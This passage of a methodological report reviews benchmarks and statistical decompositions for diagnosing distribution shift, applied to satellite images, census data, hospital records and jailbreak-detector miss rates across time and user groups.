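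The date of testing also matters. Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its answers to requests for voting advice. Answers collected from the website before and after that update could differ even with the same model and questions, and a later test through the API might not show the improvement at all.

NPR also ran its own test, and the result depended on the number of follow-up questions. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts, four of them listed candidates to consider. If next year's testers stopped at the first reply, they would record a large improvement even if the chatbots had not changed. OpenAI objected that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT, which is a reason to report first replies and later ones separately.

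States United's *AI and Elections* describes an earlier project with two rounds of tests. The first, in September and October 2025, collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI about six US states. The second, in January and February 2026, collected 402 answers about three of those states. The second round used a free ChatGPT account and tested Google AI both in an incognito session and on an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. A difference between the two rounds' totals could not be attributed to the date alone, because the set of states also changed and the type of account may have changed too. Restricting the first round to the three shared states would remove the difference in states. The two Google conditions in the second round allow a cleaner comparison, since they differ in browsing history but come from the same two months.

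## Benchmarks that vary shifts one at a time and together

A tester who knows the date, topic and author of every item can draw samples that differ in only one of these. Benchmark builders have done this mostly with images, because it is easier to label what a picture shows than who typed a prompt. Some benchmarks also apply several shifts together, so researchers can check whether the combined drop in performance matches what they would predict from each shift alone.

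### Building a shift out of labelled attributes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe every image by a list of attributes, such as shape, colour and size. One attribute is the label, which the model has to predict. If x is the image and y¹ to yᴷ are its attributes, the joint distribution is

p(x, y¹, …, yᴷ) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ).

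They assume that a shift changes only the first factor, the mix of attributes. The second factor stays the same, so small red hearts look the same in every data set. To create a shift, they sample training images with an uneven mix of attributes, then test on images in which every combination is equally common.

Suppose a model has to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, and every shape is red, yellow or blue. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways to choose 900 training images. Each entry gives the number of squares, ellipses and hearts, in that order.

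| Colour | Uniform | Spurious correlation | Low-data drift | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100, 100, 100 | 300, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20 | 150, 150, 150 |
| Yellow | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 300, 0 | 140, 140, 140 | 150, 150, 150 |
| Blue | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 300 | 140, 140, 140 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under spurious correlation, colour predicts shape perfectly during training, so the model may learn to identify colour instead of shape, in which case it would be right on only a third of the test images. Under low-data drift, red is rare in training. Under unseen data shift, blue appears only in the test. Wiles and colleagues require at least two other colours in training, which gives the model a chance to learn that colour doesn't matter.

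All three shifts in this example are covariate shifts under the definitions in the opening section, because a blue heart is labeled a heart in every data set. A new content policy would not fit the scheme, because it changes which prompts are labeled "harmful".

How much a shift hurts performance also depends on the task. Wiles and colleagues found that every method generalised perfectly when the task was to predict colour and some shapes were missing from the training set, but not every method succeeded when the task was to predict shape and some colours were missing.

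In this design the training set changes and the test set stays the same, so harder test images can't explain a drop in accuracy. A developer with a fixed detector can change only the test set. The developer can still sample prompts by attribute, but some of those prompts may be harder for any detector.

Wiles and colleagues knew which shift they had created each time, but they note that it is unclear how to pinpoint the shift in a real application.

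### Applying two or three shifts at once

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used three attributes of each image besides the label, so they could apply a different type of shift to each attribute. In CelebA, a collection of face photos, the label is gender and the other attributes are hair colour, smiling and hair style. One training set might link gender to hair colour, include very few smiling people and leave out straight hair.

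Each of the three types of shift can apply to any of the three attributes, which gives 9 settings with a single shift. Another 18 settings combine two types of shift on two different attributes, and 6 combine all three. That makes 33 settings per data set and 165 across five data sets: dSprites and Shapes3D (simple computer-drawn shapes), SmallNorb (toy figures under varying light and camera angles), CelebA, and DeepFashion (clothes). Three natural data sets (wildlife photos, satellite images and tissue slides), whose shifts the researchers did not control, bring the total to 168.

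The researchers compared 26 methods and analysed more than 100,000 models. The table gives average accuracy for the methods that involve training, whether from scratch or from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

| Method | Controlled sets, from scratch | Controlled sets, pretrained | Natural sets, from scratch | Natural sets, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
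| ResNet18, a standard network | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation (training on altered copies of images) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| De-biasing (against spurious correlations) | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Worst-case training (more weight on weak groups) | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Single-domain generalization | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Out-of-distribution generalization | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

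Pretraining helped every method. Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation works best overall. It has the highest group average in three of the four columns, but the plain network did better on natural data without pretraining. General-purpose models that take both images and text as input, used without further training, averaged 82.3% on the controlled sets and 32.2% on the natural ones.

Accuracy tended to fall further as the number of simultaneous shifts rose, except with spurious correlation. That shift alone was harder than low-data drift and unseen data together, and adding either of those to it made almost no difference.

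This comparison relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA, because the other data sets could not be used to build training sets of equal size for every setting. For example, Shapes3D had 65 training images for spurious correlation and 624 for low-data drift. Even the CelebA training sets had fewer than 230 images each. CelebA's attributes also have only two values, so if one value is left out, the training set has no variation in that attribute, which is a harsher shift than Wiles and colleagues' definition allows.

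A joint shift can reduce accuracy more than either single shift even if the two don't interact, because the separate losses may add up. With spurious correlation, the joint loss was smaller than that sum, possibly because little accuracy was left to lose. A dSprites model that relies entirely on colour is right a third of the time, no better than guessing, so a second shift can hardly make it worse.

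Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps against one type of shift tends to help against the others. Wiles and colleagues had found that no method was best everywhere. These results are compatible, since a method can help with every shift without being the best for any of them.

### Satellite images from new years and different regions

In natural data, two shifts can also hurt a model's performance far more together than either seems to alone. The main example is FMoW-WILDS, a data set in the *WILDS* collection that tests how well models sort satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. Models train on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. One test set contains 11,327 images from the same years, and a newer one contains 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Every set includes all five world regions, but no test image shows a place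 that was in the training set.

The table gives the accuracy of a standard network, averaged over three training runs.

| Region | Older test images | Newer test images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |
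| Worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% | −26.0 |

The headline result, a 26.0-point fall in worst-region accuracy, compares different regions. On the older images, accuracy was lowest in Europe and Asia and among the highest in Africa, where it then fell by 36.8 points.

Three other training methods produced nearly the same pattern, with 69% to 70% accuracy on the older African images and 30% to 32% on the newer ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found that models generally performed worst on images from Africa. The older test set has few African images, so the accuracy on them is less certain than the other figures, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

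*WILDS* concludes that the large regional gap appears only when time and region shift together, which is an interaction in the terms used earlier. Accuracy in Africa was 10.7 points higher than in Europe on the older images but 23.3 points lower on the newer ones, so the interaction for this pair of regions is −34 points.

Testing time and region separately could easily have missed the drop in accuracy on newer African images. A tester would have found nothing wrong in Africa when comparing regions within the older period, and a loss of 6.7 points when comparing periods with all regions pooled. Subtracting that loss from Africa's older score predicts 62.4% accuracy on the newer African images, about 30 points too high. Pooling hides the drop because Africa supplies only about a tenth of the newer test images, judging from the regional scores and the overall average. Comparing periods would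 have revealed it only if the tester had scored Africa separately.

*WILDS* tested whether the newer images were simply harder by training a second model on the same number of images, half of them from after 2013.

| Training images | Older test, worst region | Newer test, all images | Newer test, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 only | 58.3% | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| Half from 2002–2013, half from 2013–2018 | 56.9% | 57.4% | 48.6% |

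Training with recent images raised worst-region accuracy on the newer test from 32.3% to 48.6%, a gain of 16.3 points. Both models were tested on the same images, so test difficulty can't explain the gain. *WILDS* describes the gap as shrinking from 26.0 to 16.3 points, but the first figure is one model's drop between two test sets, and the second is the difference between two models on one test set. The model trained with recent images dropped 8.3 points between the two test sets.

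### What might have changed in Africa

*WILDS* suggests label shift as a partial explanation. African images include far fewer recreational facilities and far more single residential units than images from elsewhere. A change in this mix could lower accuracy even if the model recognised each category as well as before. For example, take a hypothetical model that is right on 75% of recreational facilities and 30% of single residential units. If the mix went from 80% facilities and 20% residential units to the reverse, its accuracy would fall from 66% to 39%.

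However, a difference between Africa and other regions can't by itself explain a fall that happened within Africa. The mix of African images would also have to change over time, or the model would have to get worse at particular categories. The researchers found no similarly large label shift between the earlier and later periods, but they describe that comparison for the data set as a whole. Because Africa contributes so few images, its mix could have changed a lot without much effect on the total. Accuracy by category for African images in each period would help settle this. (A later section explains how to divide such a fall between changed inputs and changed outcomes.)

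A shortage of training images isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Oceania had even fewer than Africa but the highest accuracy on the newer test. *WILDS* suggests that Oceania's buildings may look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may have changed faster.

The researchers saw accuracy decline gradually, with no sharp change when a new satellite sensor, WorldView-3, came into use in 2014. This suggests that something other than the new equipment caused the decline.

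### Benchmarks for time alone or place alone

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark specifically for shifts over time. It contains five data sets, one of which has two tasks. In each, models are trained on earlier data and tested on later data.

| Task | Score in training years | Score in later years | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
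| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital (AUC × 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of research preprints | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The average loss is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. The paper's abstract gives a higher average drop of 20%.

The satellite task uses images from FMoW-WILDS but pools all regions, so its loss of 4.0 points doesn't reveal the poor performance in Africa. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues train on images up to 2015, much closer in time to the test data. But their benchmark also reports the worst year instead of the worst region, so it could miss a collapse in one region.

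Splitting by date also does not guarantee that only time changes. Yao and colleagues mention changing demographics in both the yearbook and the hospital data, so the losses in the table can include the effects of population shift. The headline task partly controls for subject matter because it includes only news categories that appeared in every year.

Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, did the reverse. They studied transfer between countries and disregarded when the satellite images were taken, so two countries' images may also differ in date. For each pair of countries, they trained one model on the source country and another on the target country, then tested both on the target. They measured the loss as

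Δ = (accuracy of source model − accuracy of target model) / accuracy of target model.

If the target country's own model is 60% accurate and the imported model is 45% accurate, Δ is −25%.

The researchers then tried to predict these losses with optimal transport, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. Distances in kilometres predicted the losses poorly. Distances based on a model that converts coordinates into a description of what places look like worked better. On the satellite images, the rank correlation between these distances and the losses had a magnitude of about 0.65. A region's name therefore partly stands in for visible features such as buildings and landscape, much as a date stands in for the events around it.

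This design can't detect the regional collapse seen in FMoW-WILDS, because it doesn't compare older images with newer ones. It also includes only 25 countries, all with plenty of images, and the collapse occurred where images were scarce.

*WILDS* also tested changes in time and product category separately on written reviews, which are closer to chatbot prompts. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 points less accurate on later years than a model trained on reviews from those later years. Changing the product category sometimes reduced accuracy more. A model trained on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics was 75.2% accurate on clothing reviews, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews. For most other categories, the loss was small or absent.

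User shifts are harder to compare with these because the researchers measured them differently. On Yelp business reviews, a model averaged 71.5% accuracy for people it had not trained on, but only 56.0% for the person at the 10th percentile. Each person contributed only 25 reviews, though, and chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1%, so most of the apparent variation between users is noise. *WILDS* did not test combinations of these axes, so new reviewers in a new period could still cause problems that the separate tests missed.

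The benchmarks also don't show how often a shift causes serious harm. *WILDS* and *Wild-Time* selected data sets because they showed substantial losses. *WILDS* reports the mild results on Amazon categories and Yelp users in an appendix and leaves those shifts out of the benchmark. An average over the benchmark data sets would therefore overstate the typical harm.

### One set of driving scenes, split three ways

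Researchers can also divide a single data set along several axes in turn. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 45,000 driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using the task of predicting where road users will move. One function describes each scene along the chosen axis, and another selects an unusual part of the data, about 15%, for testing. Models train only on the rest.

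The researchers chose three axes: the number of background road users (those that human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour), how safety-relevant the scene is for the car, and the road layout. They also made a random split for comparison. The table shows how errors changed between familiar scenes and the test scenes, averaged over five models.

| Split | Error in final position | Collision rate |
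|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Background road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Road layout | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The random split made almost no difference on average, so the other changes mostly reflect which scenes were in the test. Which shift is worst depends on the measure. Scenes with many background road users gave the largest position errors but also the largest fall in predicted collisions, while safety-relevant scenes gave the largest rise.

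These changes mix unfamiliarity with difficulty, because the familiar and unfamiliar scenes are different. For instance, the unusual road layouts are mostly straight roads with few crossings. The simplest model, which uses neither a map nor other road users' positions, had a final position error 4.6% lower on those roads than on familiar ones. Training a model on similar straight roads would show how much of the other models' losses came from unfamiliarity.

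The split by background road users changes two things at once. The researchers picked the scenes with the most background road users, then removed those road users before the test. A model might do badly because the scenes were unusual or because of the edits. Running the same models on the unedited scenes would separate these explanations.

Navarro and colleagues take the small overlap between their test sets as evidence that the axes are distinct. They divide the number of scenes two test sets share by the number in either. For most pairs, the result is 8% or 9%. Two random selections of 15% would give

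0.15² / (0.15 + 0.15 − 0.15²) ≈ 8%,

so those overlaps are what chance would produce. The overlap between the background and safety-relevance splits is only 1%, far below chance. Scenes with many background road users are evidently seldom among the most safety-relevant ones. Holding out one group therefore also changes how common the other is in training. It would also be hard to test the two shifts together, because the overlap amounts to perhaps 130 of the 45,000 scenes.

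### Labelling the people behind prompts

Safety researchers could build similar benchmarks from prompts, but they would need labels for each prompt's attributes. Dates are usually in the logs, and software can estimate language and topic. A user's skill and intent are much harder to label.

CivilComments-WILDS, the toxicity data set in *WILDS*, groups comments on news articles by whether they mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. A classifier had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but only 56.0% in its worst group, which was either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one identity. These groups depend on what a comment is about, regardless of who wrote it, so the accuracy gap concerns subject matter more than users. The data set is also a poor test of change over time, because most of the comments come from a span of about a year.

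Intent may be impossible to label from text alone, because a technician and a burglar can type the same words, as in the earlier router password example. Skill leaves more traces, but a beginner may have copied a long, polished attack from someone else. Measuring skill by how long a person has used the system brings back the problem of separating practice from join date.

Errors in these labels make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector misses 4% of attacks by novices and 12% of attacks by experts, and the test contains equal numbers of both. If the skill labels are right 75% of the time, the measured miss rates will be 6% and 10%, and the gap will shrink from 8 points to 4. With equal groups and labels that are right a share a of the time for both,

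measured gap = (2a − 1) · true gap.

If the labels get worse over time, they can create a false interaction. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on old prompts and 70% on new ones, perhaps because the labeller doesn't know recent slang. The measured gap would fall from 6.4 points to 3.2 even though the detector treats both groups as before. A tester can look for this by taking a sample of users whose skill is known from each period and checking their labels.

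Attribute labels are expensive, so Jeon and colleagues tried to do without them. They used an image model to sort CelebA photos into six clusters of similar images, then trained on some clusters and tested on others. A safety researcher could cluster prompts in the same way to test whether a detector works on unfamiliar ones. But a cluster might reflect topic, format or source as easily as skill, so the researcher could not tell from the result which of these caused a failure.

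Even with perfect labels, rare combinations limit what a test can measure. DeepFashion's uniform test set has 80 images for 16 combinations of attributes, or five each. Suppose a company has 10,000 labelled attacks and wants to cover two periods, four topics and two levels of skill, which also makes 16 combinations. If the rarest combination has 15 attacks, a test set with equal numbers of each can use only 240. The company could keep all 10,000 and give each combination equal weight, but one extra miss in the rarest combination would still raise that combination's miss rate by almost 7 percentage points.

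## Splitting a failure into changed inputs and changed outcomes

Suppose a company reliably labels the attackers in its old and new test sets as novices or experts. In the old data, novices wrote 80% of the attacks, and the detector missed 2% of novice attacks and 10% of expert attacks. In the new data, each group wrote half of the attacks, and the detector missed 3% of novice attacks and 12% of expert attacks. In this invented example, the overall miss rate rose from 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% to 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 12% = 7.5%.

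Some of that 3.9-point rise comes from the change in who attacks, and some from the higher miss rates within each group. To separate them, the company can apply the new mix of attackers to the old miss rates, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.0%. The change in mix then accounts for 2.4 points and the higher miss rates for 1.5. But the company could equally well apply the new miss rates to the old mix, which gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8%. The higher miss rates then account for 1.2 points and the change in mix for 2.7. The 0.3-point difference between the two methods is an interaction, which arises because attacks shifted towards the group whose miss rate rose more.

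The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this arithmetic in 1955 to compare two groups' rates, such as death rates. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, unaware of her paper, published regression versions in 1973 to study wage differences. Oaxaca and Sierminska show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (2025) that the two approaches give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is linear. Missed attacks and user groups meet those conditions. The calculation needs only shares and rates, so a company could let outsiders check it without showing them anyone's prompts.

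Kitagawa offered two ways to handle the interaction. One averages the two orders, which gives 2.55 points to the mix and 1.35 to the changes within groups. The other reports the interaction separately, as 2.4, 1.2 and 0.3. (The next section returns to averaging over orders.)

### When the order changes the sign

A discrepancy of 0.3 points would seldom matter, but the order can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the miss rate for novices rises from 2% to 9% while the rate for experts falls from 10% to 6%. The overall rates are still 3.6% and 7.5%. If the company changes the mix first, the growing share of experts adds 2.4 points. If it changes the miss rates first, the overall rate rises to 8.4%, and the growing share of experts then removes 0.9 points. Both calculations are right, because experts were harder to catch than novices under the old rates and easier under the new ones.

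Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in intensive-care data. They used five kinds of model on 139 subsets of one data set to estimate how far men's and women's condition on admission explains the gap in their death rates. At least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Many of these reversals may be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, but a more flexible model evidently doesn't remove the problem.

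In one subset, patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in condition on admission added 2.1 points to that gap when the researchers used the relation between condition and death found among women. When they used the relation found among men, the same differences subtracted 0.7 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both orders and are wary of averaging them, because an average can hide a disagreement about the sign. In the invented case, the average of +2.4 and −0.9 is 0.75, which would suggest that the mix of attackers hardly mattered.

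### Weighting old prompts to resemble new ones

Applying the new mix to the old miss rates is the same as giving each old attack a weight. Attacks by novices get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and attacks by experts get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Importance weighting extends this to any input x, with the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

where p is how common x is in each data set. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which applies the idea to credit scoring, calls it the standard approach to covariate shift. If only the inputs have changed, the weighted old error rate should match the new one, apart from sampling error.

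Nobody knows p_old and p_new for prompts, but testers can estimate the ratio p_new / p_old with the same old-or-new classifier that serves as a blind baseline. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new prompts, a prompt with predicted probability π of being new gets a weight of π / (1 − π).

Very large weights make the result unreliable. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative. With 1,000 old attacks in the 80/20 mix, the weights above give an effective sample size of 640. If experts had written only 20 of the 1,000 attacks, each of those would get a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would fall to about 78. If experts had written none, reweighting could not correct for the missing expert attacks.

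### Comparing only the inputs that both data sets share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method called DISDE that avoids extreme weights. It adjusts both data sets towards a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p_old(x) · p_new(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x)).

If x is missing from either data set, s(x) is zero. For equal numbers of old and new examples, the method works as follows.

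1. Train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that input x comes from the new data.
2. Weight each old example by π(x) and each new example by 1 − π(x).
3. Calculate the model's average error on the old examples without weights, the old examples with weights, the new examples with weights, and the new examples without weights.
4. Subtract each of these four averages from the next.

If a kind of prompt is 99 times as common in the new data as in the old, each old prompt of that kind would get an importance weight of 99. Here, each old prompt gets 0.99 and each new one gets 0.01. If the data sets differ in size, the tester divides both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the share of new examples in the pooled data.

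The subtractions give three terms. Write R_old(x) and R_new(x) for the average error on input x in each data set. The total change is then

(E_s[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_s[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_s[R_new]),

where the subscript on E gives the distribution of inputs being averaged over. The opening term is large if the new data contain more of the inputs that were already hard. This can be called the familiar-inputs term. The middle term compares errors on the same mix of inputs, so it measures a change in outcomes. The closing term is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the new data but rare or absent in the old, and can be called the unfamiliar-inputs term.

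Cai and colleagues call the boundary between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary. The shared distribution is also a choice, but they report that their conclusions changed little across the several versions they used.

### Three census experiments

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data by creating shifts whose causes they knew. Their models predicted whether a person had a job. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each term accounts for.

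| Shift | Familiar inputs | Changed outcomes | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| From people aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| From a sample with too many young people to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of its inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to changed outcomes. When the researchers added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

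A difference between two populations therefore appeared as changed outcomes, as it did in the router-password example.

In the age experiments, one model was trained only on people aged 25 or younger, and another mostly on them. Employment is easier to predict in this group because most are still in school. For the first model, the method attributed almost all of the performance loss to unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. For the second, reweighting the existing training data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

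The unfamiliar-inputs term was still the largest in that last case, so a large value does not always mean the developer needs new data. Even inputs that are rare in the old data may be numerous enough to learn from.

### The same loss under two training methods

Cai and colleagues also applied DISDE to FMoW-WILDS, the satellite images described in the previous section, in which the years and the mix of regions change together. They compared standard training with DANN, which trains a network to produce features that are useful for the task but don't reveal whether an image is old or new. For this comparison, they replaced the input x with each network's learned features.

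| Training method | Familiar inputs | Changed outcomes | Unfamiliar inputs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

DANN made the network's features for old and new images more similar, which reduced the two input terms from 7.44 points to 1.74. But images with similar features now belonged to different categories more often in the new data than in the old, and the total loss hardly changed.

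Both methods used the same images and right answers, so whether a loss counts as changed inputs or changed outcomes depends on how someone describes the inputs. A tester who represents prompts by embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from text, could likewise get a different split from each embedding model. Neither row separates time from region, because the features don't include either one.

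### Dividing a failure by user group

A jailbreak detector shows the same problem in an extreme form. A fixed detector and threshold give the same prompt the same result in every period, and annotators who apply a fixed rule to the text give it the same label. If x is the full text of the prompt, the changed-outcomes term is therefore zero, and the whole failure counts as changed inputs, whether the cause is a new jailbreak technique or the arrival of Portuguese speakers. This division therefore can't separate temporal drift from population shift.

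DISDE is more useful here when the tester replaces the text x with something recorded about the user. Cai and colleagues allow any variable Z in place of x, including metadata that the model is never given. If Z is the user group, the two input terms together measure the change in the population mix, and the middle term is the remainder, which contains everything that changed within groups.

In the example that opened this section, the shared distribution is 68% novices and 32% experts. The average miss rate on that mix is 4.54% with the old rates and 5.85% with the new ones, so the remainder is about 1.3 points. The change in mix accounts for the other 2.6 points of the 3.9-point rise. The remainder falls between the 1.2 and 1.5 points given by the two orders because the shared mix lies between the old mix and the new one.

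To split a miss rate, the tester should include only attacks and score each as 1 if the detector missed it and 0 otherwise. If the tester resets the threshold for each period to hold the false positive rate fixed, the remainder will include the effect of the new threshold. The tester can measure that effect by rescoring the old attacks with the new threshold.

The remainder may contain no temporal drift. Suppose both groups include English and Portuguese speakers, and the company has not recorded their languages.

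| Group | Miss rate in English | Miss rate in Portuguese | Portuguese share, old | Portuguese share, new | Overall miss rate, old | Overall miss rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 2% | 3% |
| Experts | 6% | 14% | 50% | 75% | 10% | 12% |

These numbers match the original example exactly, but no kind of attack became harder to catch in either language. The remainder of 1.3 points is entirely due to population shift. It would disappear if the company added language to Z, as Cai and colleagues added education.

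Researchers in other fields face the same issue. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the Oaxaca-Blinder method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the unexplained component includes the contribution of unobserved factors. The credit-scoring framework mentioned above instead checks for changes in composition, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining gap to degradation of the model. In the two-language example, that rule would mistake a change in the detector's users for degradation of the detector.

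Recording more variables reduces this risk but can create the opposite one. If Z includes the jailbreak technique, a new technique that everyone adopts will count as a change in the mix. Even a label such as "expert" can cause this if annotators assign it based on how sophisticated the prompt is. For a population comparison, Z should describe the user and come from information recorded before the attack, such as country, language or type of account.

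### Finding the variables behind a drop

A tester with dozens of recorded variables may want to know which of them matter. It isn't enough to check which have changed. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, test separately for changes in the inputs, the labels and the relations between them. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also part of MAUVE, and the identity

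KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X).

An old-or-new classifier again supplies the estimates. Trained on only the inputs, it gives KL(X). Trained on the inputs and labels together, it gives KL(X, Y), and subtracting KL(X) from this gives the change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) uses a similar pair of classifiers. It warns against swapping models between data sets and comparing the errors. A swapped model may do badly just because the inputs are unfamiliar, which can look like a changed relation.

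These tests measure the size of a shift but not the harm it does. For example, many new product names could change the inputs a great deal without causing any misses.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh et al., 2024) looks for the variables that account for the lost performance. It divides the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and other variables V (Z in the paper), such as diagnoses. It then switches three parts of the data from old to new in a fixed order: the distribution of W, the distribution of V for people with the same W, and the outcomes for people with the same W and V. In a safety test, W could be the user group and V the topic and length of the prompt. The three steps would measure changes in who the users are, in what each group writes, and in how often the detector misses attacks with the same W and V.

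Feng and colleagues next ask how well a change in only some of the variables would reproduce the pattern of losses. If Δ is the actual change in error in a subgroup and Δₛ is the change predicted from a set of variables s, the score is

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²].

Suppose the miss rate rose by 6 points on business prompts and 2 points on game prompts, and a change in prompt length alone would predict rises of 5 and 2. If the topics are equally common, length gets a score of 1 − 1/40 = 0.975. Each variable's share is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to such scores across possible sets of variables.

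One of their models predicted which patients would soon return to hospital. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. Comparing averages flagged nearly every variable as changed, but the decomposition attributed most of the effect to two diagnoses related to drug use and mental health. Clinicians found this plausible, since over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

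Another model predicted who had public health insurance with 84% accuracy in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana. The main cause of the drop was a change in outcomes, and income was the most important variable.

### Searching for the people most affected

An average can hide a large failure in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a two-stage procedure for finding such failures. The user first sets a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance, such as 5% of the data and a loss of 5 points. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than the tolerance because of changed inputs, and separately because of changed outcomes. It searches for a likely subgroup in one part of the data and tests it on the rest, so that the search doesn't inflate the result.

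If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the loss. At this stage, SHIFT lists every explanation that the data do not rule out. A small data set rules out very little, so the listed explanations are only possibilities to investigate.

One such investigation involved a model that predicted hospital readmissions. The model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when the researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. In a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients, the loss was 15.4 points. SHIFT identified the number of emergency-department visits as a possible explanation for both changed inputs and changed outcomes. The researchers found that the hospitals had extracted that number from their records in different ways. After they corrected it, the changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.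 The apparent difference between patients was partly a difference in data processing, as in the earlier music-streaming example.

Singh and colleagues also studied health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana. They found that demographic variables could explain the subgroup losses there, whereas Feng and colleagues ranked income highest. The difference may arise partly because Feng and colleagues placed age, sex and race among the baseline variables, which don't receive individual shares. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables, gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it for everyone. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update was better.

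SHIFT can also miss real problems. In a simulation with 8,000 examples from each data set, it detected a subgroup with changed outcomes in 56% of trials.

Both methods work best with tables of named variables. Singh and colleagues ran the first stage on text, using embeddings of online comments, and found losses in accuracy. The second stage would require someone to define meaningful concepts in advance. Feng and colleagues suggest using embeddings for text or extracting concepts that people can interpret.

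### Labels and overlap

The methods differ in how much labelled data they need and in how similar the old and new data must be.

| Method | Labels needed | Overlap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Group arithmetic | Attacks and misses per group, in both periods | Every group in both periods |
| Importance weighting | Old labels to predict the new error rate, and new labels to check it | Every kind of new input also in the old data |
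| DISDE | Both periods, but the new labels can be too few to train a model | Some shared inputs |
| Hierarchical decomposition | Both periods; 3,000 to 6,000 records per data set in the case studies | Inputs of the same kinds in both |
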